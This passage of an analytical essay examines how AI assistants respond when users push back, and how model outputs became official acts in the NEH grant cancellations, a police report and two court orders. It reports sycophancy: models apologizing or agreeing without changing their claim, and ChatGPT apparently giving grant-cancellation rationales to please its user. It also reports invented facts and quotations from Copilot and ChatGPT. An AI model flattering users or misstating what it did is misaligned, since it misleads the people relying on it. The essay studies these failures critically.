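On 188 posts rated by three professional fact-checkers, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Bobek and colleagues cite a lower figure for Grok, about 54%. These differences mean little with so few posts, but the low agreement among the fact-checkers shows that many of the posts had no obvious answer. Users who get one verdict from Grok miss the disagreement they would often find by asking three fact-checkers.

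X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear under a post once enough raters find them helpful. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that received notes and those on which people consulted Grok. When a post had both, Grok usually came first, but other users had not reviewed its answer as they had the note.

### When the user objects

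Whether people should defer to an assistant depends partly on what it does when they object. Alnasser and colleagues tested how a model responds to objections, using 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. The questions were divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. After the model answered, the researchers sent one of six kinds of objection. They disputed the answer's truth, its evidence, its agreement with established knowledge, the model's competence or the model's right to give advice, or they said the advice could do harm. Each kind of objection had a mild, a medium and a strong version, such as "I don't think that's quite right" at the mild end and "That's completely false" at the strong end.

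This produced 32,340 replies from 14 models. Seven were leading models of late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the rest were older or smaller. For each reply, a language model recorded what had happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how the reply treated the user and what support it offered.

The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Yet 85.1% of the replies agreed with the user in some way, praised them or apologized, and only 2.3% openly disagreed. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still kept the claim. One model had given 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell. When the user said the date seemed wrong, it answered "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and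 apologized for the supposed error.

The share of replies containing an apology rose from 22.5% for mild objections to 42.4% for strong ones. An apology from a model is therefore poor evidence that it has changed its answer. A user who takes the apology as a correction may believe that the model checked the claim again.

Models were 9.4 percentage points more likely than usual to stand by their advice when users challenged the evidence for it, but 6.7 points less likely when users told them they had no right to advise. A doctor could answer the second objection by pointing to her license, but a model has no such credential and often refers the user to someone who does. Replies shifted authority to an outside expert or source in 28% of advice cases, but in only 6% of factual ones. These referrals were most common for health and law, where there is an obvious professional to consult, and much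 less common for politics and religion.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 yielded to the user's authority 26 points more often than average. Size and general ability didn't explain the differences between models, which probably come from how each developer trained its models.

Llama 3.3 70B labeled the replies and was also one of the 14 models tested, although a second model's labels gave similar overall results. Llama agreed with a human expert about what had happened to the claim only 71% of the time. But two human experts agreed with each other only 69% of the time, so even experts find it hard to tell whether a reply softened a claim or kept it.

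### Why yielding and insisting can both be wrong

The objections in this experiment contained no new facts or arguments, and the researchers sent them whether or not the first answer was right. Two other models rated about 96% of the first answers to factual questions as correct. On those questions, keeping the first answer was therefore nearly always right, and a model that changed its answer was usually responding to pressure.

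Real users are more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 960 right, and users object to 5% of the right answers (48) and 60% of the wrong ones (24). A third of the objections are then justified, even though only 4% of the answers were wrong. A model that never changes its answer after an objection would leave 24 people with a wrong answer they had correctly questioned, while one that always changes it would abandon 48 right answers.

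Neither policy takes the content of the objection into account. A user who writes "that's wrong" gives the model a reason to check its answer, but not yet to change it. If she adds that the letter in front of her shows a different renewal date, she has information the model lacks, and it should give way. Even the weak form of answerability requires attention to the content of a challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not meet this requirement in Suttle and Lillis's tests, where it gave way far more often when the opposing argument came from a user.

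When the question is about values, an assistant that insists on its answer also puts its own priorities in place of the user's. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for work, and the assistant says yes because it gives family more weight. If it reverses itself as soon as he objects, he learns only that it will agree with him. Instead of reversing or insisting, it could explain what its answer depended on, so that he can see whether he disagrees about the facts or about what matters.

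### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidelines for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with opposing convictions. Under it, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political questions and may decline to give one when asked, but should be plain where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* calls for an objective point of view by default, with a fair account of the main positions on contested questions. The practical difference is small, though Anthropic's text treats Claude as possibly having a view that it keeps to itself, while OpenAI's concentrates on not steering the user toward any view.

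Both documents say that expressed confidence should match how likely the answer is to be right. The *Model Spec* also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a model shouldn't hedge every answer to be safe, because hedging makes a right answer less useful.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution both tell the model not to flatter users and to respect their right to make their own decisions. The *Model Spec* says the assistant shouldn't change its stance just to agree with the user, and that it may raise concerns but should accept the user's final choice. Anthropic's constitution addresses reliance more directly, accepting it when the person would endorse it on reflection, such as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn how to write it.

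Such rules are hard to apply, as an invented conversation from Sharma and colleagues shows. A tired user with a report due, who hasn't eaten by early afternoon, asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but adds that the user knows the situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The researchers classify the first reply as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. But the user asked for a decision about lunch and would probably be glad afterwards to have received one. Leaving the decision to the user matters more when the question is whether to end a marriage.

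### Do the models comply?

Neither study was designed to test compliance with these documents, so the evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude gave confident verdicts on people after hearing only one side, which fits poorly with a mediator's caution. But the conversations took place the month before Anthropic published the constitution, and the rates depend on Claude's own ratings.

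They also tested a preference model, which developers use to shape an assistant's behavior. It scores possible replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful belief, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best reply from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the batches grew, whereas it would have fallen if the preference model had tended to score those replies lower. For the tired user, the preference model scored the directive reply higher.

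The grading in this test was noisy, and sometimes two replies with the same advice received different grades only because one added "you know best". A preference model is also only one part of training. Still, the result suggests that this kind of training won't teach a model to leave decisions to users unless the developer makes that an explicit goal. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but hasn't disappeared. It also says that reducing sycophancy further wouldn't be enough, because many users ask the assistant to decide.

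The results of Alnasser and colleagues are relevant to the rule against changing an answer to please the user. GPT-5.2 almost never dropped a claim under pressure, which is consistent with the *Model Spec*'s guidance on factual questions, but it was much less likely to keep its advice unchanged when the user objected that the advice could cause harm. Anthropic's models varied. When users said that a factual answer was false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 23 points more often than it usually did. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, kept its claims at least 24 points less often than the average model, whatever the objection.

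## How does a model's output become an institution's decision?

Someone who lets an assistant decide whether they should leave their partner acts on the verdict themselves, but an institution can act on a model's verdict against people who never saw the conversation. For the output to become the institution's decision, somebody has to adopt it by recording it, signing it or acting on it. Outsiders rarely see this happen, but a lawsuit over canceled grants produced an unusually full account.

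The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US government agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received letters canceling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. In May 2026, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that the people behind them had no power to make them. She used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials had chosen which grants to cancel, and she decided the case without a trial because she found the essential facts undisputed. Because this is a single trial court's ruling, other courts don't have to follow it, and an appeals court can overturn it.

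### Staff, keywords and ChatGPT

NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Expert panels read the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the chair decides. The agency very rarely cancels a grant. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, in cases where the grantee had broken the terms.

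In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and several other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) responded by rating the agency's recent grants. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending. Both were in their twenties and had no experience with grants or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He then asked ChatGPT about the grants that staff had rated "not applicable".

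These three reviews covered different grants and produced different kinds of results, though news reports tend to merge them. Some of the details come from an index of the court exhibits by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs.

| Review | What the reviewer looked at | Possible results | What Fox did with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | Grants awarded since January 2021 | High, medium, low or not applicable | Marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI |
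| Fox's keyword search | Grant descriptions | "Craziest Grants" or "Other Bad Grants" | Used his own picks to add to the staff's list |
| ChatGPT | 1,162 grant descriptions | "Yes" or "No", with a short explanation | Copied the answers and explanations into the lists |

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants on the basis of ChatGPT's outputs. That can't be right, because DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists, and even if ChatGPT had answered "Yes" to all 1,162 descriptions, at least 315 grants must have reached the lists some other way. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government canceled as related to DEI, but she doesn't say how many were identified by staff, by keywords or by ChatGPT.

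The staff's work also changed before it reached the lists. A "low" rating presumably meant that a grant had little to do with DEI, but Fox marked all the flagged grants the same way, so nobody reading his list could tell a "low" from a "high".

### From a history of plastics to "#DEI"

For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet. He and Cavanaugh never read the applications. He always used the same prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It told ChatGPT to start with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation, and stay under 120 characters in total. Fox didn't define "DEI", and he admitted he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term.

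One of the grants was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic". According to its description, the plastics industry persuaded or pressured city officials between 1950 and 1980 to rewrite building codes and waste programs in its favor. The evidence came from cities such as New York, Los Angeles, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. The parts of the description that McMahon quotes don't mention race, sex or any disadvantaged group.

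ChatGPT's answer was "Yes", followed by the explanation that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes. The answer ended with "#DEI".

This explanation is a fair summary of the project followed by a label, and nothing in it connects the two. The prompt made this more likely by requiring the model to begin with "Yes" or "No", before it wrote any explanation. Unless the model produced a reasoning trace first, the explanation can't have helped it reach the verdict. The reply also ran to nearly 180 characters and used the phrase "this description", which the fuller version of the prompt in the ACLS index prohibited. Fox evidently did not reject replies that broke his rules.

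Fox stored replies like this in a column headed "DEI Rationale". The heading suggests that every cell contains a reason. Someone scrolling through hundreds of rows would see a "Yes" and a sentence beside each grant.

ChatGPT's answers depended on the descriptions. It answered "No" for a program in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss writing about war, because the program "focuses on veterans". But it answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans. The deciding difference between the two seems to have been ethnicity.

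McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. He may be right, but the wording of the question could explain many of the odd answers on its own, because almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or identity. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum whose description promised an "inclusive" exhibit, and a careful person answering the same question might have flagged it too. The wording is a less convincing explanation for ChatGPT's answer about the history of plastics.

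### A letter over the chairman's name

The lists went to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some of them made no sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let projects continue if their rationales showed no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

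They had also been hurrying McDonald. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had put no such pressure on them, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

Fox sent most of the cancellations on April 2. DOGE had drafted the letters and, according to McMahon, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. The letters said that the grantees' projects no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the terms of the grant, although nobody had checked whether any particular grantee had complied. They didn't mention ChatGPT or DEI, so grantees couldn't learn what Fox had asked about their projects or what the answer had been, and couldn't point out that the answer was wrong.

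After the grantees sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none showed how anyone had chosen the grants. After McMahon ordered it to add to the record, it handed over about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword search and the use of ChatGPT.

### Whose classifications were they?

In court, the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers by arguing that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She held that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

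McMahon gave several reasons. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case where he had disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale and spared the grant. Fox also defended some of the answers under oath. He agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed Black Americans in 1873, was DEI, explaining that "It's focused on a singular race." Finally, McMahon pointed out that courts punish lawyers who file briefs containing citations that an AI invented, and those lawyers could also blame ChatGPT if that were a valid excuse.

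Fox's testimony is the strongest evidence of adoption, but it covers only the few grants the lawyers asked him about. For the others, McMahon relied on the fact that DOGE had used the answers without reviewing them. This seems right, because otherwise an agency could avoid responsibility for its lists by choosing not to read them.

An agency is responsible for its use of a clerk's classifications even though the clerk can judge. The government could therefore have been responsible for ChatGPT's answers whether or not they expressed judgments, so McMahon didn't have to decide whether they did.

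McMahon also ruled that McDonald had not made the decision to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair and gave DOGE no power over them. McDonald had only let DOGE use his name, and McMahon called his signature "a fig leaf". The cancellations therefore had no legal effect, or, in Austin's terms, they misfired.

### How the steps work together

The person who writes the question strongly influences the result. One NEH grant would have paid to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and ChatGPT classified the grant as related to DEI because the recordings were "valuable cultural heritage". The concerts often included patriotic marches by John Philip Sousa. If Fox had asked whether the project related at all to patriotism, the answer would very likely also have been "Yes", and he could have used it as a reason to keep the grant.

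The required format then removes signs of doubt. Staff could choose among four ratings, but the prompt allowed ChatGPT only two answers. It would have had to ignore the instructions to reply that a description was too short to tell. As with the insurance claim that lacks a date, a weak "Yes" looks the same as a strong one afterwards.

Each time someone copies an answer, some information about its source can be lost. Fox's working spreadsheet contained ChatGPT's replies, the final list contained rationales without an author, and the letters contained neither the replies nor the rationales. But written prompts and replies can also preserve evidence. Ascher points out that the exchange with ChatGPT showed the government's discriminatory motive with a frankness that is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who judged the same descriptions on a hunch would have left much less evidence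 for a court to find. The evidence helped the grantees only because they sued and the judge insisted on seeing the documents.

An official's signature gives a model's answer official standing. Officials can reasonably sign off on other people's work, and NEH's chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. But a chair knows that experts have read the application, and can ask them for their reasons or reject their advice. McDonald didn't know where the rationales had come from, and when he objected, DOGE overruled him.

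Afterwards, everyone involved can attribute the decision to someone else. The government told the court that McDonald had made the final decision, but McDonald had written to Fox that the decision was DOGE's. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step".

It is less clear how much ChatGPT affected the outcome. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to get a grant canceled. But a "No" offered little protection. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists, 1,057 of them labeled as DEI, and DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years. If these counts are comparable, DOGE canceled roughly 420 of the 460 grants without the label, or 91%. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". For many grants, then, ChatGPT probably supplied a reason for a cancellation that would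 have happened anyway.

### The police and a match that never took place

The British case of West Midlands Police involved a false factual claim rather than a verdict. In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham acted on police advice and barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. The police had supported their advice with a report that mentioned trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never been played.

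Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told members of Parliament that his force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself in a letter, saying he had since learned that the match came from Microsoft's assistant Copilot. He retired a few days later.

Nobody here forced the model to say "Yes" or "No", so a model's error can enter an official decision without a restricted format. The other steps were much the same. Someone moved Copilot's answer into an intelligence report without saying where it came from, which gave it the standing of police information. The committee relied on the police and had no particular reason to look up an old football fixture. Unlike the government in the NEH case, Guildford blamed the wrong source apparently because his force had not told him the right one.

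Copilot's error may not have changed the outcome. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces, reviewed the affair and concluded that the force had looked for evidence for the position it already wanted to take. People are less likely to check an answer that agrees with what they have already decided, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague.

### Court orders that judges withdrew

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. An opinion by Julien Neals in New Jersey, in a securities case, contained invented quotations and misstated the results of earlier cases. An order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in education, named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

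Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of the judge's chambers. A law clerk for Wingate had used another AI system, Perplexity, to help draft the order. Each judge said the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

These orders differ from the NEH letters because the judges had the power to make them. Despite its errors, Wingate's order was a real order for as long as it stood, and it would have remained one if nobody had noticed them. A document with errors can therefore do more harm when its signature is valid, because people have to obey it.

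The errors were discovered quickly because lawyers for the parties read the rulings and complained. The lawyers knew the case and had a reason to look for mistakes, and the judge had to take their objection seriously. NEH's grantees knew their own projects just as well, but the letters contained nothing specific they could object to.

A court can also use a model openly. In 2023 a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, used ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs and included his questions and its answers in the text. Many lawyers criticized him for consulting it, which they could do only because he had shown what he asked.

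### Do human reviewers catch wrong outputs?

Agencies often promise that a person will review whatever a program recommends. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require this kind of oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable because someone is supposedly watching it.

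To measure how well reviewers check a system, researchers need to know when the system was wrong, as well as how often reviewers disagreed with it. From 2014, Polish job centers used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, and clerks changed its result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. This could mean that the clerks approved its results without thinking, or that the program was nearly always right.

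The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program that gives each family a risk score, and workers decide whether to investigate. For a while, a software fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

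The checking worked there at least partly because the workers had information besides the score. They had heard what the caller reported and could look up the family's records. The reviewers of the NEH list had only a short description and a rationale based on that description.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on when they see the output. In 2024 Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in a simulated system, with advice from a supposed AI. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before deciding for themselves. An official who receives a finished list with a "Yes" beside every grant is in this worse position, because the official sees the model's answers before assessing the grants.

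Reviewers may be no more careful with advice from people than with advice from algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm had made them more alert.

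These studies mostly tested scores and brief advice, and fluent rationales may be harder to resist. Yet McDonald did recognize that some of ChatGPT's rationales were wrong. One project would have digitized old medical books with liftable paper flaps, and ChatGPT connected it to DEI, citing "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers later showed McDonald this rationale, he agreed that it mischaracterized the grant.

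He also had little time. At one minute per grant, reading 1,477 entries would take nearly 25 hours, even without opening the applications. But more time would not have saved the grants, because DOGE rejected the objections he did make. Ascher recommends that agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. The officials also need the power to overrule it.

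### Reasons written for someone else's result

In the NEH case, ChatGPT produced both the verdict and the rationale. An agency could instead let one program decide and have a language model write the reasons. Pasquale and Malgieri warned against this in 2023 in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*.

Pasquale and Malgieri's example is disability benefits in the United States, where many people wait months or years for money they are entitled to. Of about a million people who applied in one year, 36% succeeded at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 received their benefits late. Software already speeds up some claims by searching the forms for the names of very serious diseases. Pasquale and Malgieri imagine a more ambitious program that gives points for the words in a file and approves anyone with at least 100. It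 might deduct 50 points if a claimant can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can't go farther than 300 feet.

People can understand a rule like that, but a program that learned from a huge number of past cases might contain so many exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, that nobody could explain a particular score in words. A claimant who is refused has a right to reasons, so the agency would be tempted to have a language model write some in the style of earlier rulings.

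Suppose a claimant scores 80 because the program deducted points for certain phrases in her doctor's notes. The language model receives her file and the result, and writes that she is ineligible because her treatment records have a gap last spring. Past refusals have often mentioned such gaps, so the letter is convincing. She finds the missing records and appeals. If the gap never affected her score, the score is still 80, and she has spent months disputing a reason that played no part in the refusal.

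One could reply that human judges also sometimes settle on a result first and look for reasons later. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed evaluating AI-written opinions by their quality, and accepting them if expert judges can't tell them from opinions written by human judges. Pasquale and Malgieri answer that writing an opinion can change a judge's mind. A judge may start with a vague idea of what a statute allows, read it closely while drafting, and discover that the case has to come out the other way. When a language model writes reasons for a score that is already fixed, nothing in the file can change the score.

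This is a better argument than Pasquale and Malgieri's claim that language models only predict the next word and don't understand what they write. The experiments on internal assessments make that claim doubtful as a general rule, and Pasquale and Malgieri don't need it, because even a model that understood the file perfectly would be giving reasons for a result that a different program had reached in a different way.

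Officials didn't need AI to give grantees false reasons in the NEH letters, which all used a single template. But grantees who compared their letters would soon notice that they all gave the same reasons, whereas ChatGPT wrote a separate rationale for each project description it received. Separate rationales make it look as if someone considered each project, and a language model can produce a thousand of them for very little money.

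Pasquale and Malgieri would still let agencies use scores to approve claims quickly, without giving individual reasons. They would require regular audits and a general explanation of how the system works, and only a person could refuse a claim that was even slightly plausible. They argue that nobody can reasonably object to receiving a benefit. That argument works for disability payments, where approving one person doesn't prevent the agency from approving the next, but it would not work for an agency with a limited budget, like NEH. Each grant NEH approves without giving reasons leaves less money for other applicants, who may reasonably ask why they lost.

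## When does the law count an automated output as a decision?

An agency can send a letter announcing a decision that nobody made. If the recipient acts on it, a court may have to decide whether to go by the letter or by what actually happened inside the agency. In 2018 three Australian judges divided over this question in a case about a tax debt. The letter came from an ordinary template, not a language model, but the same question arises whenever an agency sends text that no official has read.

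### A letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and an officer named Ian Celantano took on the request. According to Pintarich, Celantano told him by phone that if he paid by February 2015 it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked him to put that in writing for the bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office wanted the tax paid while it considered the interest.

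Celantano typed some details into a template, and the office's software produced and sent a letter that he didn't read. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. That was about $318,000 less than the November total. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. Three weeks later, Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request. In May 2015 the office refused most of it and asked for another $344,604.90, and a year later it agreed to waive part of the interest.

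Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used the letter to waive the interest and could not decide the matter again. He lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), although all three judges thought the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt.

The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive interest had two parts. Someone with the power to waive it had to reach a conclusion through a "mental process", and an outward act had to express that conclusion. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano, who wrongly believed he could not waive more than $75,000, had reached no conclusion about the interest, and nobody else had considered the request. The majority took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal, where everyone agreed that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion and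 the dispute was about when it became final.

Justice Kerr agreed that a decision usually has both parts, but he didn't think it always needs them. He asked whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the power to waive the interest, was handling the request, and meant to send Pintarich a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. A court order also remains a decision when it doesn't express what the judge intended, which is why courts have procedures for correcting slips. But Kerr said a taxpayer could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no power over taxes.

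Kerr warned that the expectation of a human mental process may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already leave many decisions to software. The majority thought a mismatch like this one was "unlikely to arise very often". That is harder to believe when a language model writes the letters, because the wording is new each time and the agency can't check it just once, as it can with a template.

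### Who bears the loss?

Under the majority's ruling, the person who trusted the letter bears the loss. Pintarich still owed the interest, although he had arranged his borrowing around the letter. Kerr noticed that the bank might lose as well, because it had made the loan after seeing the letter. Neither side had raised the bank's position in court.

Under Kerr's approach, the tax office would have lost the interest, at the public's expense. But agencies would not have been bound by every mistake. The tax office could have argued that its decision was legally invalid because it was made by mistake. It chose not to, so Kerr could not rule for it on that basis. On his view, an agency needs a legal ground to withdraw a letter, and it isn't enough that the officer intended something else.

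Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter had created a contract, or that estoppel prevented the tax office from going back on what it had led him to believe. He raised these arguments only after the appeal judges asked about them, and the court refused to consider them because the tax office might have presented different evidence if he had raised them at trial. Someone in his position might therefore still win on one of these grounds. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal, as Huggins recounts in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018).

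The majority's test can also help the recipient. Suppose an official sends an unread letter refusing a disability claim. If nobody reached a conclusion, nobody has refused the claim, and the claimant can insist that someone consider it. On Kerr's approach she has received a refusal, and she may have to challenge it before a deadline. To use the majority's test, though, she has to show what happened inside the agency, which holds the evidence. The court knew what Celantano had been thinking mainly from his own account.

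The majority accepted that its test might not suit every legal question. In an earlier case, two organizations had asked a local council for permission to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A court held that when the council granted one request, it also refused the other, even without thinking about it separately, so the losing organization could ask for a review. Courts may be more willing to find that a decision was made when the question is whether someone can challenge it.

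The tax commissioner and the officials who acted for him held the power to waive interest, and neither opinion depended on whether the software had reached a conclusion. Even if a language model had read Pintarich's file and formed an internal assessment of his request, this would presumably not have supplied the missing mental process, because a model is not one of those officials.

### Statutes that deem

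Legislatures can deem a computer's output to be an official's decision, so courts must treat it as one whether or not an official thought about the case. Kerr cited Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Huggins mentions a 2017 list of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for 11 Australian federal agencies. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

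Deeming makes the agency responsible for the result and usually gives the recipient a decision to appeal. But it applies only to the powers and arrangements the statute covers. A law that lets an agency use an approved program to register business names doesn't cover an employee who pastes a hardship claim into a chatbot and sends off the reply.

Most of these statutes also date from a time when "computer program" meant software that followed rules someone had written. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a computer's decision with one more favorable to the applicant if the program was "not functioning correctly". That test is fairly easy to apply to a program that adds up an applicant's points wrongly. It is harder to apply to a language model that gives different answers to the same file on different days, because the model may be working exactly as its developers intended.

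Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated ruling only if another law permits it and the ruling involves no discretion and no margin of assessment. Under that rule, a program could calculate a fee but not decide whether special circumstances make it fair to waive the fee. The restriction keeps full automation out of cases where an official has to judge, however good the software is.

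Australia has been considering a general law on automated decisions. In 2023 a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework after Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From December 10, 2026, a narrower change will require organizations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. Someone in Pintarich's position could learn from such a policy that software was involved, but not whether he could rely on the letter.

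### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. A law that authorizes such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

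Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by having one calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

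The Court held that the score could be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the Court read the term broadly. It relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no way to find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank would not know.

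The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A company therefore breaks it by making such a decision when no exception applies, even if the person affected never objects.

Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and notes how heavily the Court depended on the German court's account of what banks do. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the case then went back to the German court, which had to establish whether the score played a determining role in this refusal. The same score might therefore be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another bank weighs it against other evidence. That makes it hard for a scoring company to know its duties, but it also prevents a bank from presenting an automated refusal as a human decision just because an employee pressed the button.

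A US court reasoned similarly in the NEH case when it held that the government had adopted ChatGPT's classifications. But the US court used heavy reliance on the output to hold the user responsible, while the European Court used it to apply Article 22 to the company that produced the score.

The SCHUFA ruling doesn't contradict the majority in *Pintarich*, because classifying an output as a "decision" has different legal consequences in the two cases. A broad definition would have helped the individual in both, but Pintarich wanted the letter to count as a decision so that it would bind the tax office, while the woman in the SCHUFA case wanted the score to count so that the law would restrict it.

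An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A language model could easily write a readable explanation, but the experiments on reasoning traces give little assurance that it would describe what produced the result.

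In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to the change.

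### Meaningful human involvement

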